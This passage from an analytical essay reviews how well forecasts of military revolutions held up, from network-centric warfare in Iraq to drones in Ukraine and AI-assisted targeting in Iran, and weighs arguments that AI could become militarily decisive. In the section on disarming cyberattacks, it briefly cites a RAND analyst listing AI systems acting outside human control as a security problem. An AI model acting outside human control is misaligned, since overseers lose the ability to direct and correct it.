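In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with a much smaller ground force than the coalition had used in 1991, and took Baghdad in three weeks. Many vehicles carried Blue Force Tracker, which displays the positions of friendly units on a digital map. *US/UK Coalition Combat Operations during Operation Iraqi Freedom* credits such systems with making American and British ground forces more effective. That is plausible, because units that know where their neighbours are can move faster with less risk of shooting at one another.

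The network provided much less information about the Iraqis. On 2 April an American battalion of about 1,000 soldiers seized a bridge over the Euphrates, and early the next morning it fought off at least 5,000 Iraqi troops with dozens of armoured vehicles. Its commander told MIT's Technology Review the following year that he had received almost no warning of the Iraqi force. The Americans won anyway, much as the Marines had at al-Burqan in 1991. This supports Stephen Biddle's argument that the skill of both sides mattered as well as the technology.

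About 140 American troops had died in Iraq when President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May 2003. An insurgency followed, and by the end of 2011 the total was close to 4,500. Murray (2015), in *Technology and War*, blames intelligence organisations that did not understand the language or culture, and a shortage of troops. He argues that Rumsfeld and his advisers kept the invasion force small because they largely believed the forecasts of the 1990s. Drone footage could show a man digging beside a road, but not whether he was farming or planting a bomb, or, if it was a bomb, why his neighbours would not report him.

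Networks did help with part of this war. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces in Iraq, had his units share intelligence widely and let junior officers act on it. By his account, their raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to 300 a month two years later. This way of working was close to what the theorists called self-synchronisation, and it badly damaged al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. But violence across the country fell only after 2006, when the United States also sent more troops and many Sunni tribes changed sides.

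### Lebanon and the end of Future Combat Systems

Israel tried similar methods against Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, in July and August 2006. Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was an air force general who hoped to win mainly from the air. On the first night, Israeli aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets, which intelligence had located beforehand. But Hezbollah also had thousands of small rockets that it could hide in orchards and bunkers, and its fighters communicated partly by buried cable. They fired nearly 4,000 rockets in 34 days and were still launching more than 200 a day at the end. Israel sent in ground troops, many of them reservists with little recent training, and lost about 120 soldiers.

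By then the US Army's Future Combat Systems was also in difficulty. Its light vehicles depended on a network that revealed nearly every hidden enemy, but at Anaconda surveillance had found fewer than half. If a vehicle survives each encounter only half the time, its chance of surviving five is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

Roadside bombs in Iraq made matters worse, because a buried bomb is hard to detect and a crew can drive over it without seeing an enemy. The Pentagon bought thousands of heavy trucks with mine-resistant hulls, almost the opposite of what the Army had planned.

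In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced he was cancelling the vehicles. He said their design, which relied on information to make up for thinner armour, did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the whole programme that summer. The Army had spent about $18 billion on it, and the estimated total cost had risen from about $92 billion to $160 billion.

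### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war became the first long one in which both sides could watch the battlefield constantly. A small drone hovering over the front sends video to an operator, who can direct artillery or an explosive drone at any target in the video. Soviet officers had imagined a network like this in the 1970s as an expensive system for a superpower, but by 2024 a platoon could have one.

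The drones are cheap enough to waste. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, cites an estimate by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that ten drones costing $500 each can disable a $10 million tank. Suppose each drone has one chance in four of hitting. The chance that at least one of the ten hits is

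$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

If jamming cuts each drone's chance to one in twenty, the figure drops to 40 per cent. Sending 50 drones would raise it back above 90 per cent for $25,000, still a tiny fraction of the tank's price. Milley and Schmidt also wrote that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war.

Both sides looked for ways to stop the drones. Russian jamming disrupted GPS and the radio links between drones and their operators. Ukrainians responded with drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect, and with software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack if the link fails. *The Evolution of Airpower*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the fibre too unwieldy for battles involving thousands of drones and expects more autonomy instead. But it judged in 2025 that armed forces had barely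 used AI-enabled autonomous weapons in combat. In most Ukrainian attacks that used the steering software, a person still chose the target.

The result looked more like the First World War than the quick victories the American theorists had promised. Tanks could not gather for an attack without being seen, so infantry moved in small groups and lived in trenches and cellars. Neither air force could control the sky. Russia launched more than 11,000 missiles, drones and other airborne weapons at Ukraine between September 2022 and October 2024, by CSIS's count, but did not force it to give up. Artillery remained important, partly because shelling disrupts jammers and air defences so that drones can get through. Arquilla writes in his 2026 essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that Russian troops had recently been gaining ground more slowly than the British did on the Somme in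 1916.

Wirtz sees the drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom he quotes, calls it an age of "precise mass", in which armies can afford huge numbers of accurate weapons. On this view the forecast of the 1990s was right but early. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde disagree. They ask why finding and hitting targets efficiently had not broken Russia's defences if it wins wars, and they see precise targeting in Ukraine as a supporting activity in a war of attrition.

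They are judging different forecasts. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that tanks might move into a supporting role and that drones would become more important, probably within two decades. That describes the war in Ukraine well, though the changes came about ten years later than he predicted. Cebrowski and Garstka had promised that the side with the better network would leave its enemy with no options. This has not happened in Ukraine, and it is hard to see how it could when both armies have good networks. A 1990s Project on Defense Alternatives essay came closer than either forecast when it compared a war between two such armies to the Western Front.

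Wirtz thinks it is still too early to judge what drones would do against a stronger force. An army with better surveillance, jamming and air defences might break through before drones could stop it.

### AI and the bombing of Iran

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was closer to what the theorists had hoped for. Israeli agents launched drones from inside Iran against its air defences, and within days Israeli aircraft could operate over the country almost freely. CSIS credits technology and training, but also spying and surprise. American bombers then struck Iran's nuclear sites. The operation succeeded militarily but did not settle the dispute, since the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months later.

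The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. The Americans used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources to help select targets. According to Arquilla, they hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks. If the counts are comparable, that is roughly three times the 152 targets the coalition attacked in the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War.

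Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one, and he blames this haste for strikes on schools and hospitals. His calculation assumes that officers review targets one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each target, but the extra time would help only if they used it to check the data. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. Arquilla writes that the AI had relied on information from before the school opened a decade earlier, and that the people who approved the strike did not check recent satellite images.

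Arquilla also argues that the bombing failed to make Iran's government submit. He has long criticised strategic bombing, but he does not oppose military technology in general. He co-wrote an influential 1993 article predicting cyberwar, and he thinks AI-guided drones are transforming battles on land and at sea. He argues that AI helps an air force hit more targets without making it clearer which targets, if any, would cause a government to give in. American planners had the same problem when they were choosing targets in German industry in 1943.

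Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the same doubt. Israeli software, including a system called the Gospel, recommended targets much faster than human analysts could. The bombing killed tens of thousands of people, yet Hamas had not capitulated by June 2025, when Barrett-Taylor and Wilde published their article. We can't tell how much AI contributed to these campaigns, because we don't know how they would have gone without it, but a faster supply of targets was not enough for a quick political victory.

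### Grading the forecast

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The technology will work | Held for guided weapons and data links; failed for seeing everything that matters |
| It will have the stated effect | Held for defeating unprepared armies; failed for ending wars |
| Opponents will not offset it | Failed |
| All this will happen by a given time | Guided weapons came on time; the decline of the tank came about ten years late; lockout has not come |

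The forecast failed most on its third claim. Mud, trenches, couriers and cable all reduced what the network could detect, and they cost almost nothing. Critics had predicted this in the 1990s, so the forecasters could have anticipated it. The insurgency in Iraq also partly contradicted the second claim, because a victor can destroy an army quickly without knowing how to govern the country.

In 1997 the Air Force predicted that it would become possible, in the first quarter of the 21st century, to find and track "anything of consequence". This forecast is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. American forces bombed the school in Iran two months after that deadline passed.

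## How often are military revolutions missed instead of overpredicted?

Strategic bombing, Strategic Computing and network-centric warfare all fell short of forecasts. A historian could just as easily pick three revolutions that governments failed to prepare for and conclude that armed forces expect too little of new technology.

A fair count needs four boxes. In this table, a revolution counts as forecast if the government in brackets planned around it beforehand.

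| | The revolution came | The revolution did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Atomic bomb (United States) | Victory by bombing cities (Britain); machine intelligence by 1993 (United States); lockout by networks (United States) |
| Not forecast | Submarine war on trade (Britain, 1914); fast tank warfare (France, 1940) | Sensors that make the oceans transparent (United States, 1990s) |

All three disappointments fall in the same box. If three forecasts failed and $h$ others came true, the share that came true is

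$$\frac{h}{h+3}$$

That is zero if $h$ is 0, 50 per cent if $h$ is 3 and 80 per cent if $h$ is 12. The three failures are compatible with any of these values.

Judging forecasts of military revolutions also requires counting the technologies that forecasters passed over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government looks at 100 technologies over a century. It predicts that ten will cause military revolutions, and three do. Of the 90 it passes over, two also cause revolutions. Seven of the ten forecasts failed, but they were still informative, because a technology the government picked had a 30 per cent chance of causing a revolution, against about 2 per cent for one it passed over.

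### Submarines and carriers

Britain went to war in 1914 without a serious plan to protect its merchant ships from submarines, although Admiral John Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, had warned about them. He argued in a memorandum that submarines would keep large warships and trade out of the Mediterranean (Fisher, 1913). In May 1914 he sent the prime minister another memorandum, on protecting shipping in wartime (Fisher, 1914). A member of Parliament later asked whether Fisher had warned in it that the submarine had destroyed the basis of traditional naval strategy (Hansard, 1918). Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy in 1914, did not believe that a civilised country would sink merchant ships without warning.

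The government was wrong mainly about what its enemy would be willing to do. In April 1917 alone, German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Britain then grouped its merchant ships into escorted convoys, and losses fell. Fisher's warning about trade therefore looks better judged in April 1917 than at the end of the war. He was wrong about the Mediterranean, where large warships operated in both world wars.

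Navies only partly missed the importance of aircraft carriers. Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, writes that navies had not settled the roles of carriers, battleships and submarines before the Second World War, and that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor advanced American naval doctrine. But the US Navy had already ordered eleven large carriers in 1940, so it expected carriers to matter, though it underestimated how much.

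The First World War may be the largest missed military revolution. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* describes 1914 to 1918 as a revolution that made almost all earlier doctrine for large land and naval operations obsolete.

### Why revolutions look obvious afterwards

Conetta, an analyst at the Project on Defense Alternatives, wrote against American reformers who thought they could clearly foresee the next revolution. He argues that once an idea succeeds, historians tend to treat earlier doubts about it as unreasonable.

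His main example is France in 1940. Between the wars, France spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other power. About a fifth of its defence spending went on the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. Most French people saw the line as an advanced technology that applied the lessons of the last war. The French also built tank divisions and tested them in exercises. They studied the Spanish Civil War, which seemed to confirm their view that tanks should support infantry. Germany's defeat of Poland in 1939 did not settle the question, because Poland was a much weaker opponent.

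Most of the German general staff also did not realize what their army could do to France, even while the attack was under way. Germany adopted its bold plan partly because Hitler insisted and partly because the Belgians had accidentally obtained its original, more cautious plan. Conetta concludes that Germany's advantage came more from its willingness to take risks than from better foresight.

The French air force missed one military revolution partly because it overpredicted another, strategic bombing. Its leaders followed Douhet and wanted to bomb distant targets, so they resisted preparing to support the army. Their quarrel with the army and successive ministers led to purges that affected more than half of the service's officers. France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, but in the 1940 campaign France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands together flew only 1,610 combat aircraft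 against Germany's 3,270.

Defenders could counter even the German method. A single French infantry division in prepared positions, with almost no tank or air support, held up three reinforced German divisions for two days south of Amiens in June 1940. The Soviet army stopped the Germans at Kursk in 1943 with much deeper defences, supported by tanks and aircraft.

Conetta shows that intelligent people can miss a revolution for good reasons, but one campaign can't show how often this happens. He recommends that armies respond to uncertainty by building prototypes and running competing trials, so that they can change quickly when a war shows which ideas work.

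### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

A better way to fill all four boxes is to list the technologies first, forecast each one, and check the whole list later. Michael O'Hanlon, the Brookings analyst who had questioned the revolution of the 1990s, did this in a book published in 2000, rating how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. He started with the limits that physics sets, read the engineering literature, and then asked experts, including some at American weapons laboratories, to comment on his ratings.

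He rated each technology's progress as moderate, high or revolutionary. Moderate meant improving performance by perhaps 20 per cent at most, high meant 50 to 100 per cent, and revolutionary meant that the technology could do important battlefield tasks that were impossible before. He rated two technologies revolutionary (computer hardware and software), eight high and 19 moderate.

In 2018, O'Hanlon checked his own technology forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. Both technologies he had rated "revolutionary" kept that rating. Of the eight he had rated "high", seven, including chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, had made only moderate progress, while the eighth, robotics, had been revolutionary. Of the 19 he had rated "moderate", 17 kept that rating, and radar sensors and missiles rose to "high".

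Whether he predicted too much or too little depends on where we draw the line:

| What counts as a success for the technology | Forecast and came | Forecast but did not come | Came without a forecast | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary progress | 2 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| At least high progress | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

On revolutions, he missed one and overpredicted none. On fast progress more generally, he overpredicted seven times and missed twice.

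O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, but his ratings were correct for only 19 of the 29 technologies. Rating them all "moderate" would have been correct for 24, but it would have missed all three revolutions, which are the changes a military planner most needs to know about. The marks are O'Hanlon's own judgments, and he made them two years early. In 2018 he still described drones as important but limited to niches, which looks too cautious after their use against tanks in Ukraine.

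His most serious miss was failing to foresee how vulnerable to hacking computers would make weapons, though he had expected computers to improve enormously. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. A 2017 Defense Science Board study he cites found that nobody could confidently vouch for the cyber systems of almost any major American weapon. The table omits this miss because "cyber vulnerability" was not one of his 29 categories, so its count of misses is a minimum.

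O'Hanlon thinks he missed these changes because they came from combining technologies. Military drones improved when small, cheap computers made other components more useful, and the wars after 2001 gave American forces an urgent reason to use drones. A forecaster can study 29 technologies one at a time, but they form 406 possible pairs and 3,654 groups of three. Predicting what an armed force will do with any of these combinations is harder still.

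O'Hanlon has since become more willing to expect a revolution. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), he added ten categories, including AI and offensive cyber operations, and judged that change might be faster than in the previous 20 years. In a later Defense News article, he still doubted that the change would match that of the Second World War, partly because nuclear weapons would continue to deter great powers.

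### Would the technology exist?

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), US Army researchers Kott and Perconti checked 81 forecasts about the technology of 2020, taken from five sets of 1990s writings, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts, each on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A technology counted as available if any country had a proven prototype, was selling it, or had used it, even experimentally.

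The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Albright with a similar pattern. About 80 per cent of the forecasts made in 1967 about computers and communications in the year 2000 were right, compared with fewer than half of those about other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends in computing that forecasters could already extend.

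These impressive scores came from a fairly easy test. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed caveats such as "if research succeeds". They also left out chemical and biological warfare, which accounts for three of the seven technologies that O'Hanlon was too optimistic about. Some of the statements were sceptical, such as O'Hanlon's forecast that laser weapons would not be available, so 0.76 is not the success rate of optimistic forecasts. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the statements, so this is not a fully independent check on his scorecard.

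A different test can give a very different result. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti also cite, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's team required an event to happen close to its predicted date. An event predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived.

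Their study also scores forecasts only on whether the technology would work by a given date, not on whether it would change wars or whether opponents would offset it. The network-centric forecasters would have scored well, even though the lockout they predicted never happened. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that appeared without a forecast, which they describe as perhaps the study's most profound limitation.

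### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in the history of technology in general. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measures a jump by how many extra years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

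*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends and reports that ten events each produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress in at least one of them. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained such a jump. The jumps occurred only about once per trend per thousand years, but they accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

Three of the ten events were new weapons. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in 1957, cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the earlier record was about one mile. But it had little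 military effect because its shells were small and it could only hit a target as big as a city.

Some jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. Aircraft got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace argues that somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump in delivery speed.

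An invention can also be important without causing a jump in measured performance. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the boom in deep learning, did not produce a jump of more than ten years' progress in image recognition. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, did not raise the record rate of fire, but they helped Prussia defeat Austria in 1866.

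The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, and Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for good examples. The 32 per cent figure is therefore not a normal rate for technology, and the researchers describe it as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had seen a big jump. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. Both steps relied heavily on his own judgment. One reader objected that the whole approach takes the wrong point of view, since shipbuilding may have progressed gradually in Europe but was a sudden shock to the Aztecs. This is a good objection for military purposes, because a weapon that an enemy developed gradually can still take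 a country by surprise.

### Is there a base rate?

O'Hanlon found revolutionary progress in 3 of his 29 technologies, or about 10 per cent, over roughly 20 years. This is close to Sempere's lower estimate, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Sempere looked at the whole history of each technology. Even if O'Hanlon's list were a random sample, which it is not, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. Revolutionary progress in a technology also may not cause a revolution in war.

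The surveys do support a rough starting assumption that a technology probably won't be revolutionary within 20 years if nobody has made a good argument that it will be. They also suggest that forecasters are better at predicting developments in computing than in vehicles and weapons, and better at predicting what will exist than how armed forces will use it.

How much to discount a forecast depends on the share of forecast revolutions that happened. O'Hanlon's two correct forecasts of revolutionary progress are far too few to estimate that share. A researcher would have to collect the forecasts that governments took seriously over a long period, including the forgotten ones, before checking how they turned out. None of these studies did that, so they do not support any particular percentage for the discount.

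## What do threshold arguments about military AI claim, and who rejects them?

Base rates are weak evidence about any single technology, so the strength of a threshold argument about AI depends on its explanation of what would change and why. Proponents have described four main ways AI could suddenly become decisive. Few of them say exactly how capable the AI would have to be, so the last column of the table is approximate.

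| What AI would do | Why it might be decisive | AI it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up weapons research | One country gets weapons decades ahead of its rivals' | Systems that can do most of a scientist's work, including designing better AI |
| Launch a disarming cyberattack | The victim can't command its forces or hit back | Systems far better than the best human hackers, though perhaps at little else |
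| Find hidden nuclear forces | The attacker can destroy them before their owner fires them | Systems that help invent better sensors or combine the data from existing ones |
| Plan better than any human staff | The enemy falls into traps it can't foresee | Systems that reliably look more moves ahead than people can |

### Faster weapons research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about weapons research in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will quickly design much better AI, which will speed up the rest of science. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones. He thinks the resulting military advantage would be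 decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that AI could discover a "superweapon" that gives one state a strategic monopoly. They don't want any state to seek such a monopoly, and they recommend that rivals deter each other from trying, much as the nuclear powers deterred each other in the Cold War.

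OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numerical example. It describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the point otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and sensors would already be fifty years ahead of those expected at the end of the last submarine's service life.

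The factor of ten is an assumption, and a demanding one. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose half the work on a sensor is theory and design, and half is building it and testing it at sea. Making the first half a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall speed. Even if AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work a hundredfold, the project goes only 9.2 times faster. Anyone who predicts tenfold progress therefore has to explain how AI would shorten the sea trials too, perhaps by making most of them unnecessary.

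Experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI might slow science down, because researchers could keep using a wrong theory for longer if it gives good predictions.

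In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues considered it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as surprising as the quantum algorithms for breaking encryption. But they already worried that AI's growing ability in mathematics and algorithms could threaten even encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

Mathematics is the easiest field to speed up, because a researcher needs no laboratory and $p$ can be close to 1. Developing an undersea sensor is harder to speed up, because somebody still has to build it and test it in the ocean.

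### A disarming cyberattack

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company could produce on demand the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He said AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Such a strike was one of his five problems, and the others included amateurs building dangerous weapons and AI systems acting outside human control.

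In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, defence officials consider a more complete defeat. They ask whether a six-month lead in AI could be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" (quoted in Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*).

The usual answer is the air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that AGI would have no reliable way around one. He also points out that Russia had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine but did not disable the country.

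To be reliable, a disarming attack would have to get into almost every important system and work everywhere at about the same time. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on USB drives, but it took years to prepare and damaged one kind of equipment.

The political scientist James Fearon examines attacks on nuclear command systems in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that cutting a country's communications disarms it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. For messages that must travel by radio, he suggests adding printed tables of random codes to ordinary encryption. This should survive any advance in codebreaking, because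 no amount of computing can break a truly random code that is used only once.

Fearon concedes that if one side's AI could find every vulnerability in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command network, that side might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic.

Fearon adds that the same abilities would help a defender find and close its own weak points, so the net effect is unclear if both sides have them. One side could still gain these abilities first, perhaps well before AGI. Pruet and colleagues give cybersecurity as their example of "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas.

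### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Russia and three NATO countries rely on missile submarines to survive a surprise attack and strike back. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent AI could improve sensors enough to find even the quietest of them. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this might happen. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, but they have to be kept very cold. If AI discovered a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures, a navy could spread such detectors across an ocean. As of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

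Fearon doubts that any sensor could make a first strike safe. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that it could never test together. If a country has 100 such targets and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is

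$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

That calculation assumes the attacker's chances against each target are independent. A believer can reasonably object that a new magnetic sensor might expose every submarine at once, since they all have metal hulls. But a magnetic sensor in the sea can't find the mobile launchers.

The defender can also change where it keeps its weapons or how it delivers them. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't go. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop. A country that expected to lose its missiles might smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

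Decoys are cheaper still. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and 2,000 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies each object correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will identify 19 of the launchers and mistake 100 decoys for real ones. The attacker then has to hit 119 places, and the launcher the software missed survives.

Some analysts think mathematics limits how good such software can get. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining data from many sensors to track many objects is computationally intractable, so even a superintelligent system couldn't be sure of doing it in time. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a January 2026 RAND report that Geist helped write calls the problem NP-hard. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly when there are many objects.

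This argument has a gap, because an attacker needs only a good enough answer in the case at hand, not a method that always works. The simpler version of Geist's point, that no algorithm can locate a submarine if the data contain no trace of it, is stronger.

The disagreement is largely about time. Fearon expects the defender to respond to each new threat, as countries did throughout the Cold War. If an attacker's research moved ten times as fast, a defender that needed 15 years to build a new kind of submarine would respond too late. But the attacker would also have to build its sensors and spread them across an ocean, which the defender would probably notice.

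Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection even a small nuclear force gives. The country has a tiny economy, 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, but its enemies still can't safely invade it. He concludes that AI could make a country immensely rich and well armed without letting it conquer a nuclear power.

### Planning beyond human ability

Pruet and colleagues propose a less familiar threshold, based on how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably see. They use the term "traps" for moves that look good at first and turn out badly only later.

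Suppose a commander can shorten a supply route by sending everything over one bridge. The army benefits for the next five decisions, but at the sixth the enemy destroys the bridge while the army is on the far side. A staff must look six decisions ahead to see the danger, so improving its foresight from two decisions to five doesn't change the outcome, but improving it from five to six saves the army. A side that always sees further than its opponent can set traps the opponent can't recognise.

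The computing power needed to look further ahead grows quickly. If a commander has ten options at each decision, there are a million possible sequences of six decisions and ten million of seven. Looking one decision further therefore takes ten times the computing power, unless the software can ignore most of the bad options. Programs that play chess and Go do this extremely well, but both players in those games can see the whole board.

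Weisiger mainly objects that an opponent can be deliberately unpredictable. If a general chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even the best planner will guess wrong half the time. A good sensor could still spot the troops once they set off, so randomness offers less protection after the march begins. Weisiger also points to Germany's attack on France in 1940. If the Allies had recognised the plan sooner, they might have encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the attack as the best option available, but it would still have been risky.

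Lindsay doubts that machines can take over command. He accepts that sensors observe, weapons act and AI predicts, but thinks that judgment, the choice of goals and values that gives a war its purpose, remains a human job. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of an AI general, but it doesn't answer the arguments about weapons research or submarines, because a human leader with ordinary judgment could order an attack using a sensor that AI had invented.

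Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at "approximately zero", if AGI means one system that exceeds people in every area. He expects machines to win at many particular tasks, as they already do at chess, so a few impressive results can't refute him. But a chess program can only play chess, while a single model, as Pruet and colleagues point out, can now hold a conversation, write software, translate between languages and solve some advanced mathematical problems. Such a model is still far from exceeding people in every area, though its abilities are hard to describe as skill at one task.

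### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

Zachary Burdette and six co-authors at RAND think AI could change how armed forces should fight, but they don't expect it to remove the need for large numbers, concealment or local commanders. Their January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace.

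They model the first competition with a model that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised during the First World War. Each side loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it and how effective each enemy is, so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that doubling a force makes it four times as deadly. The larger force fires twice as many shots, and the enemy has to spread its fire over twice as many targets.

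In the example that ScienceBlog reports, one air force has 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other has 950 simple ones. If each excellent fighter is nine times as effective, the strengths are

$$9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 \times 950^2 = 902{,}500$$

so the cheap force wins. It destroys all 300 opponents and has $\sqrt{902{,}500 - 810{,}000} \approx 304$ aircraft left.

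ScienceBlog says the better fighters kill nine enemies for every one they lose, but in this model that is true only when the two sides have equal numbers. With 300 against 950, they start by killing $9 \times 300 / 950$, or about 2.8, enemies for each loss. If they killed nine for each loss throughout the battle, they would win and lose only about 106 of their 300.

AI matters here because it makes the large force affordable. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. RAND's researchers estimate that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as such a fighter would. If the 300 excellent aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the 950 cheap ones would cost about as much as 202 of them, so the winning side would have spent a third less.

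The result depends on all 950 fighting at once. If they arrive in ten groups of 95, their combined strength is $10 \times 95^2 = 90{,}250$, and the better side destroys every group while losing about 17 aircraft. Cheap aircraft therefore need bases, fuel and communications good enough to bring them to the same place at the same time.

It also depends on the figure of nine, which is an input that the model can't test. RAND's researchers took it from the advantage of the Me 262, Germany's jet fighter of 1945, over the propeller-driven P-51 Mustang. They suggest that this is about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. Aschenbrenner would reject that assumption. If superintelligent design made each of the 300 aircraft a hundred times as effective, the other side would need more than 3,000 to win, and 950 would have no chance.

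The report's other findings also point to gradual change. AI helps the side that is searching, but it can also help the side that is hiding by managing decoys, fake radio traffic and the timing of troop movements. Front-line units will still know things that headquarters doesn't, so commanders will have to let them make decisions. In cyberspace, AI may help defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. But the defenders' AI would also become a target. According to ScienceBlog, an enemy who took over an AI security monitor would have a way into the entire network.

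### How quickly can armed forces use it?

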